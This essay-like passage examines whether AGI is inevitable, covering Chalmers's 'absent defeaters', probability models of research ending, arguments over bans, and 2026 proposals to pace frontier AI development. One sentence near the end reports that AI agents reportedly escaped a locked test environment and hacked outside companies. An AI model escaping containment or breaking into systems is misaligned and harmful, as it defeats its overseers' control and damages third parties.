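Chalmers makes his claim conditional with the phrase "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Others are motivational, such as people not wanting to build AI or preventing others from building it. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely.

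Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, takes "absent defeaters" to mean that nothing gets in the way. On that reading, Chalmers would be saying only that AI will arrive unless something stops it, which could be said of anything.

Chalmers saw this problem and narrowed his definition to avoid it. Suppose researchers have plenty of money and want to succeed, but nobody ever finds a method that can reach human-level AI. This obstacle is not a defeater, because people never had the capacity to build human-level AI, so Chalmers's claim would be false.

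His definition lets him move directly from the claim that people will be able to build AI to the claim that, absent defeaters, they will build it. He assumes that anyone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. The argument therefore depends entirely on whether people will be able to build AI, and the "absent defeaters" condition adds no evidence about that.

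### Would any successful science get there?

Philosophers of science have had a related debate about whether scientific results are inevitable. Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asks whether any other successful investigation of the same subject would have reached the same results. The physicist Steven Weinberg thinks that physicists will arrive at the same final theory wherever they start. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a history of particle physics, thinks that an equally successful physics could have developed without the idea of quarks. Hacking deliberately leaves the question open.

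His question assumes success, which is what is in doubt for AI. It also concerns what scientists find out, and Kinzel notes that Hacking's "results" exclude technological applications. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, observes that people who think scientific results are inevitable might readily accept that their applications are not. Someone could believe that every successful science of the mind would discover the same principles, and also that nobody will ever use them to build an AGI.

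Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, argues against everyone on Weinberg's side that to know a result was inevitable, we would have to know that the questions, methods and institutions behind it were inevitable too, and nobody knows that. We can avoid this objection by saying that quarks were inevitable "just as long as" all those things were in place, but then we admit that the discovery depended on things that could have been different. Kidd concludes that claims of inevitability are either trivial or impossible to justify, though the second kind may still be true.

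The objection that nobody could know enough is a serious problem for the claim that AI is absolutely inevitable. To be sure that AI will arrive whatever people do, someone would have to know that no war, ban or loss of interest could end the research first.

The charge of triviality is much weaker. "A wine glass dropped from a tenth-floor window onto concrete will break" depends on somebody dropping the glass, which nobody has to do. The claim is still informative, and a glass that bounced would prove it wrong. The claim that AI is relatively inevitable is also explicitly conditional on human choices. Kidd is right that this is a large concession, but a claim that includes one can still have content.

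### What a condition has to specify

A conditional claim is trivial if its condition already includes the result. The usual example is "AI will arrive if research continues for as long as it takes". If "as long as it takes" means "until AI arrives", the sentence means only that AI arrives in the futures where it arrives, which is equally true of perpetual motion machines.

The claim "AI will arrive if research never stops" is better because it could be false. Research can go on forever and still fail, as the example of an annual chance that shrinks by 3 percent a year showed. But nobody could discover that the claim was false, since its defenders could always ask for more time. If Sandberg is right that intelligent life has only finite time, the condition can't be met.

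To have content that people can check, the condition has to specify the effort, the duration and the resources. For example:

*If at least as many people as now work on building AGI for the next two hundred years, with at least as much computing power as now, they will succeed.*

People in 2226 could find out whether this claim was wrong. It needs to specify a level of effort, because otherwise a single hobbyist would count as continued research. Bostrom's phrase "effectively cease" is meant to exclude such cases, but it leaves open how much research is enough. The claim also needs a definite figure for resources, because "as much computing power as the task requires" again assumes success. It also matters whether the effort stays constant or grows, since ideas may get harder to find.

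Ogburn and Thomas, sociologists who studied multiple invention, came close to this in 1922. Kelly (2010) quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" People could have had both inventions without ever building an electric railway, so the condition didn't assume the answer. But they left out whether anyone wanted electric trains or could pay for them.

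### Inevitable by when?

Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues against the belief that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable. One objection is that "inevitable" sets no time limit, and given enough time almost anything will happen. By that standard, human extinction is inevitable too, if only because of the laws of thermodynamics.

Borretti finds it somewhat better to say that something is "*n*-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. If someone says that AGI is 5-inevitable, we can check the claim in five years. Borretti thinks this claim is false, and so is the claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because only a few companies can do the leading work, at enormous cost, and governments could regulate them. This is an objection to absolute inevitability within five or ten years, and it leaves open whether the companies would succeed in that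 time if nobody stopped them.

People often argue that AI will come eventually and then talk as though it will come soon. Specifying a date also exposes this mistake. The first claim could be true even if AI took hundreds of thousands of years. Borretti mainly criticizes a further step, from "it will happen eventually" to "so we might as well build it today", and compares it to arguing that, since I'm going to die someday, I may as well die today.

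AI could be inevitable without being *n*-inevitable for any *n*. Suppose research continues forever, with a constant 2 percent chance of success each year. The chance that AI still hasn't arrived keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it. It is more useful to choose a probability of success and ask how long it takes to reach it. In this example, the probability passes 95 percent after 149 years and 99 percent after 228.

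Judgments about inevitability also depend on when people make them. AT&T showed a working picture phone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and put commercial versions in phone booths, but it never had more than about 500 paying subscribers and dropped the product ten years later. Forty-five years after the fair, The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, reported that video calls were free and worked well but still weren't common. Kelly could see a case that the picture phone had to happen and a case that it might never catch on, but video calls are now routine.

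Kelly distinguishes a technology that somebody builds at least once from one that comes into general use. He considers the first kind of inevitability trivial, because sooner or later "some mad tinkerer" will put together almost anything that can be put together. This is believable for jetpacks, which one person can build in a garage, but much less so for AGI if the leading systems cost hundreds of billions of dollars, as Borretti says. A single AGI would be enough for this kind of inevitability, but building even one may take a large organisation.

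An outcome can also become inevitable over time. Kidd mentions a colleague's suggestion that an Allied victory in the Second World War was not inevitable in early 1939 but was by late 1944. Similarly, AI might have been easy to prevent in 1956 but very hard to prevent later.

### A race between success and stopping

A numerical example shows how much the two kinds of inevitability can differ. Suppose researchers have a 2 percent chance of achieving AI each year. If they fail, there is a 0.5 percent chance that research ends for good that year, because of a disaster, a permanent ban or anything else. Otherwise, they try again the next year with the same chances.

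In any year that research is still going, the chance of success is 2 percent. The chance that they fail and research ends is 0.98 × 0.005, or 0.49 percent. In the remaining 97.51 percent of cases, nothing is settled. These undecided years can't go on forever, so the overall chance of success depends only on how the first two figures compare:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.0049) ≈ 0.80

(If *p* is the annual chance of success and *q* the chance of stopping after a failure, the general formula is *p* ÷ (*p* + *q* − *pq*). Here that is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.005 − 0.0001).)

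AI would be certain if research never ended, but its overall chance is only about 80 percent because research may end first. The first century accounts for 74 of those 80 percentage points, so later centuries add only about 6.

In this example, the common claim that anything possible will happen given enough time applies equally to research ending. If AI kept failing to arrive, research would be certain to stop eventually. Bostrom makes the same point about a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. The cycle will end "with probability one" unless the chance of breaking out shrinks fast enough, but it may end in extinction rather than a great technological advance.

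The table gives the overall chance of AI for other values. The middle row uses Davidson's figure of 1/300 as a constant annual chance.

| Annual chance of success | 0.1% chance of stopping | 0.5% chance of stopping | 2% chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 1/300 | 77% | 40% | 14% |
| 2% | 95% | 80% | 51% |

The risk that research will stop matters much more if AI is slow to arrive. Someone who thinks success is close can almost ignore that risk, but someone who accepts Davidson's figure can't, even though both would agree that AI is certain if research never ends.

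The numbers are only an illustration. If the annual chance of a permanent, worldwide end to research is 0.5 percent, the chance over a century without success is 39 percent, which is high for such an event. A fifty-year ban wouldn't count, because in this model it would delay AI without making it less likely to arrive eventually. Bostrom argues that giving up a technology for good would require preventing every country and underground movement from continuing, and keeping the policy in force for tens of thousands of years.

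The risk may also fall over time. Bostrom gives reasons to think that humanity will be much harder to wipe out if it survives the next few centuries, for example because it may have settled other planets by then. If the 0.5 percent chance of stopping shrank by 3 percent of its value each year, the overall chance of AI would rise from 80 to about 91 percent.

A 13 percent chance that AI is impossible would lower the original 80 percent to about 70.

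### Who thinks AI is inevitable?

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. The strong camp includes the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Bostrom belongs to the weak camp. In Fisher and Severini's account, he thinks the outcome depends on whether technology keeps developing as it has and whether superintelligence is feasible. He thinks both conditions are likely to hold but neither is guaranteed.

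Fisher and Severini divide the sceptics in a similar way. Weak sceptics such as Theodore Modis make long-range forecasts of their own and dispute the optimists' curves. Strong sceptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden doubt that such forecasts are worth making. The strong sceptics' position resembles Kidd's, since someone can hold it without believing that AI will never arrive.

The division into strong and weak mainly concerns confidence, and it can hide the conditions people attach to their claims. Vinge (1993), for example, predicted a "Singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He meant a point at which beings more intelligent than humans take over driving progress. But his best-known sentence about it is conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He accepted that it might be impossible, either because Penrose or Searle was right about machines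 or because single neurons did so much computing that the hardware of 1992 was ten billion times too weak to match a brain.

Vinge had no such doubt about human choices. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because the economic and military advantages are so great that a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He therefore supplied □R, the premise that most arguments for inevitability leave out, which makes his claim absolute about what people do but still relative to what is possible.

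Vinge's claim is also broader than a claim about AGI. He thought that greater-than-human intelligence might come from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biology. If engineers improved the human brain and never built an AGI, he could still have been right.

Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", so he was less certain than "it will" suggests, or became so.

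Kurzweil comes closest to claiming absolute inevitability. According to Fisher and Severini, he describes the Singularity as humanity's "destiny" and derives this from his law of accelerating returns. But a past pattern, however long, can't show what would happen if people decided to act differently.

Bostrom and Vinge could agree about everything machines can do and still disagree about whether AI is inevitable. Vinge thinks no law or government could stop the research, while Bostrom thinks stopping it permanently would be extremely difficult but possible.

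## Whether the research will continue

Vinge's view that no law or government could stop AI research has newer defenders. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people will inevitably build machines that can replace human workers entirely. The three founded Mechanize in the hope of bringing this about. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if bans slow it, and conclude that the only real choice is whether to build such machines now or let somebody else build them later.

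Their claim covers more than AGI, because "virtually all human jobs" includes physical ones. But machines that did all those jobs would include an AGI. If nobody can stop the research, it continues in every open future, as absolute inevitability requires.

### The case that nobody can stop it

Barnett and colleagues begin with the history of invention, from which they conclude that inventions follow quickly once the necessary parts exist. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had lived apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained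 GPT-4 in 2022.

Like the older lists of multiple inventions, this one includes only things people did invent. It is also weak evidence about whether an invention can be prevented, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult from making aluminium.

They therefore argue separately that a ban on AI would fail. They accept that many countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. But countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, and cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite international opposition. They infer from these cases that bans fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so they think a country that refused it would soon fall behind.

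Rivalry between companies adds to the pressure to continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the leading developers to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everybody slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

Even if all this is right, it shows only that research will continue. Barnett and colleagues argue that the research will succeed because a machine can "in principle" perform any task, but that leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine.

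### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Grace (2022) replies in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people pursue very few of the technologies they could. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Sometimes people neglect a valuable technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

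AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases in detail. Cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Drug companies might have had covid vaccines more than a month earlier if they had tested them by deliberately infecting volunteers, but medical ethics prevented this. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse.

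These are large sums to give up, but it's unclear who could have collected them. A company that cooled the planet, for example, couldn't charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to strong temptation, and expects AI's developers to keep more of the value they create. The cases therefore show that a benefit to the world may not be enough to get a technology built, but not that companies or governments will turn down an equally large benefit to themselves.

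In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that Mechanize's rule about decisive advantages can't be proved wrong. If people build a technology, the rule's defenders can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if people don't, they can say it didn't. But we can estimate the advantage before we know whether people will build the technology, as AI Impacts did for geoengineering. The estimated advantage of AGI is enormous, so the rule predicts that no ban on AI will last, and a lasting ban would prove it wrong.

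Drago's better objection to the history concerns the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. The Aztecs had wheels, but only on children's toys, and carried their goods on foot. Barnett and colleagues could answer that wheels are now common in Mexico, but those came from Europe. If the Aztecs had been the only people on Earth, they could have gone a very long time without using the wheel for anything but toys.

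Drago also thinks people can steer technology by building substitutes, as when governments subsidised solar and wind power until they could compete with coal. He hopes for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues think such tools will eventually lose to AI that replaces workers, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can make a thousand cleaning robots. Even if Drago's tools sold well, they would prevent AGI only if they drew money and researchers away from it.

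### When racing makes sense

Grace's main disagreement with people who describe AI as a race is about what the winner gets. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two sides each decide whether to build. A side loses 1 unit by building. If only one side builds, it takes 10 units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, each side should build regardless of what the other does.

Now suppose that building AI might destroy everything. If it did, both sides would lose their 10 units, and any builder would also lose the cost of building it. The table shows one side's expected gain or loss.

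| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Build: −1. Hold back: −10 | Build: 9. Hold back: 0 | Always build |
| 50% | Build: −6. Hold back: −10 | Build: −1. Hold back: 0 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | Build: −11. Hold back: −10 | Build: −11. Hold back: 0 | Never build |

If *d* is the chance of disaster, building while the rival holds back is worth 9 − 20*d*, which is negative once *d* is above 45 percent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*d* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until *d* reaches 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each side does best by making the same choice as the other.

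Grace made up these payoffs and says that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If we raise the loss from a disaster to 1,000 units, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to just under 1 percent, and the upper one stays at 90 percent. So over almost the whole range, neither side has a reason to build unless it expects the other to.

This makes an agreement look much easier to reach than in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating. Borretti similarly argues in *On Inevitability* that if Americans can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and that neither government wants to destroy itself.

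But people disagree about *d*. A government or company that thinks the danger is negligible will see an ordinary arms race and build an AGI. Its rivals then have a reason to build one too, even if they think a disaster is more likely than not, so one such participant is enough to start the race. An agreement needs everyone who could build an AGI to take the danger seriously, or some way to force those who don't.

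### A small number of companies

Borretti thinks so few people could build an AGI that stopping the research is practical, and questions how something so centralized could be inevitable. By Borretti's count, only two companies are at the frontier. Both are in the same city, and the same few researchers keep moving between them and Google DeepMind. Only the United States and China are competing to build an AGI. The spread of nuclear weapons must have looked far harder to prevent than this decades ago, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

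Two is probably too low, since Google's systems are about as capable as the other two companies', but the number is still small. The researchers are also scarce. Drago reports that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another half a billion.

A ban would have few targets because so few companies and researchers are involved, but that doesn't mean any government will impose one, and the number of companies may grow. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling about sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing to train today will take about $130,000 worth in five years. The scarcity of researchers may also matter less as AI systems take over more of the research.

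Borretti also says that the leading companies have little political power to oppose regulation. That's hard to believe of companies whose product the American and Chinese governments both regard as vital to national security.

Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, says we should notice who claims that AI is inevitable. AI companies profit when customers think they have no choice but to buy AI. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago adds that nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen anyway. But Mechanize's founders say people can hasten the outcome, so recruiting is consistent with their view. Their interest in the conclusion is a reason to check their argument carefully, but the argument could still be right.

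Eisikovits's example is the smartphone, which seemed an unchangeable fact of life until American schools began to ban it from classrooms. The bans are good evidence that people can change how they use a technology, but they are less relevant to whether people can keep one from existing, since the pupils still have phones at home.

### The record of bans

Sandberg has collected examples of attempts to ban or control technology, and the results are mixed. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, mostly to please its dairy farmers. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but programmers could copy the code and send it anywhere. File sharing has continued despite years of prosecutions. Drug laws have not stopped people from making or taking drugs, though they have sharply reduced scientific research on those drugs.

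Other bans have done better. A 1977 treaty prohibits militaries from modifying the weather on a large scale, and nobody has a useful weather weapon. In 1995 the United Nations issued a protocol against lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868, when states banned exploding bullets, that they had banned a weapon of military interest before its first use in battle. Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Few countries have nuclear weapons. Governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict the raw materials and equipment, and put pressure on countries that wanted a bomb.

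None of the successes is a close match for AGI. Weather modification was unreliable when the treaty banned it. Armies seem to have little interest in blinding lasers, and some have developed lasers that dazzle people instead. Sandberg thinks the restrictions on cloning worked simply because hardly anyone wanted it, but he also says that "None of the bans have been watertight". For example, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, and later went to prison.

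Nuclear weapons are the closest match, because governments wanted them badly, but one side is arguing about whether a technology's spread can be limited and the other about whether anyone will build it. Treaties and pressure have limited how many countries have the bomb. They did not prevent the first one, which the United States built within seven years of the discovery that uranium could split. AI arrives as soon as anybody builds one AGI, so a treaty that kept AGI to two countries might be a great achievement, but it would not have prevented AI from arriving.

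Sandberg concludes from these cases that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rule. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

AI meets the condition about equipment, because the leading companies train their models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, and these centres are much easier to find than a drug laboratory. But an inspector also has to know what the chips are doing, and AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a powerful AI may look the same as one updating a search engine.

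A finished model, by contrast, is a file, as easy to copy as encryption software. Easy copying matters a great deal for controlling how AI spreads, but less for preventing the first AGI, which somebody has to train before anyone can copy it. The falling cost of training is a bigger problem for a ban. If the trend continues, regulators who only have to monitor a few giant data centres this decade may have to monitor ordinary offices in the next.

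The incentives to develop AI resemble those behind past failures to stop a technology. Customers, investors and armies all want it, and no single authority governs both the United States and China. In favour of a ban, Sandberg argues that the law affects research and business more than it affects the use of a technology. Unlike drug dealers, researchers mostly work openly for employers who obey the law. As long as building an AGI takes thousands of such people and billions of dollars, the American and Chinese governments could probably stop it if they agreed to. It is much less likely that they will agree, or that they could still stop it thirty years from now.

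That could change if people come to see AI differently. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that Mechanize assumes humanity will never get better at acting together. AI Impacts finds that memorable accidents, such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, shape attitudes for decades. AI may already be having such accidents. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

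### Delay and prevention

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology, but deny that they can do without it forever. Grace thinks people often wrongly infer that delay is worthless because it can't be permanent. A thirty-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone now alive, even if AGI still arrived eventually.

Lasting prevention is much harder, because every later government has to keep the ban. Suppose a worldwide ban comes up for renewal every ten years, with a 90 percent chance of renewal each time. It would last a hundred years on average, but the chance of it lasting more than a thousand years is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a 99.3 percent chance of renewal each time.

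A long delay can also make further delay easier or harder. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and AI Impacts thinks this is partly why nuclear power still struggles to compete. A pause in building large AI models might likewise slow the field's progress even after the pause ended. But if chipmakers kept improving chips for games and phones, AGI would become cheaper to build each year the pause lasted, and so more tempting.

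Research can also shrink without a ban. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the AI winters among cases where people failed to pursue a technology despite a seemingly strong incentive. If investors lost several hundred billion dollars on AI, they might be slow to try again. But both earlier winters ended, and neither stopped research completely.

### What people were proposing in 2026

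Until recently, few people inside the leading AI companies publicly asked for ways to slow down. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

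Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the letter's signers want the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter would not itself slow anything. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls creating such means "building the brakes". It says that the case for having brakes is quite strong, and that the hard questions are whether particular restraints would work and do more good than harm.

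In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them, and it would allow the government to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

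Amodei opposes a general pause, and the waiting period he proposes would only slow research. If companies would otherwise produce a model subject to the wait every nine months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to a year, and ten generations of models would take ten years instead of seven and a half. The power to block training could have a larger effect, depending on how often a government used it.

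White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers backed Amodei's September call while policymakers struggled to agree. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's November plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous and that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but doubts that the industry should set its own speed. Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

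David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the government's role. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that companies are free to slow down if they want to, and that official approval is unnecessary because the threat of lawsuits over harmful products should keep them careful. He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules for their own benefit. Under Sacks's approach, each company would decide alone whether to slow down, and in that situation companies that fear their rivals keep going.

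Other people want the research to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The ban could be temporary, though nobody can say how long it would take to meet those conditions. It would not cover AGI as such, so someone could obey it and still build a machine that only matched people, if it were possible to stop there.

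Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, had proposed a stricter, indefinite limit on the computation anyone may use to train or run a neural network. Aguirre would keep AI systems from becoming better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks, "Not now, perhaps not ever". Of these proposals, this comes closest to ending the search for AGI, though it would allow research on weaker systems to continue.

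A fixed limit on computation would delay AGI but not prevent it, because developers need less computation each year to match earlier models. Aguirre suggests that models may become superhuman beyond about 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. At a sixfold improvement each year, developers could use about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2026 to match what took 10²⁵ in 2024. Governments could therefore prevent AGI only by lowering the limit repeatedly.

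### How the belief can make itself true

Fisher and Severini warn that people who think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first. A company or government that expects its rivals to succeed wants to do so before them. Each one's spending then convinces the others that the race is real. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

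Grace's game shows how this could happen. When the chance of disaster is in the middle range, each side does best to copy the other, so both building and both holding back are stable outcomes. If both sides believe that building is inevitable, both will build, and each will be right about the other. If each instead believed that the other would hold back, both would hold back, and they would again be right.

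A bank run works in the same way. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. They were right that it would fail, but the failure doesn't show that the bank was unsound the day before or that it would have failed if they had left their money in. Similarly, if AGI arrives because people believed it was bound to, their prediction was correct. But the claim that it would have arrived whatever people believed was false, because they might not have built it if they had believed otherwise.

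The belief can affect only how hard people try. No amount of confidence would have produced a perpetual motion machine, and if AGI turns out to be infeasible, a race to build it will be an expensive failure. The belief can also lead people to try to slow or stop the research. People who expect AGI soon and think it dangerous are the most likely to ask for a ban, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to be able to slow the technology they were working on.
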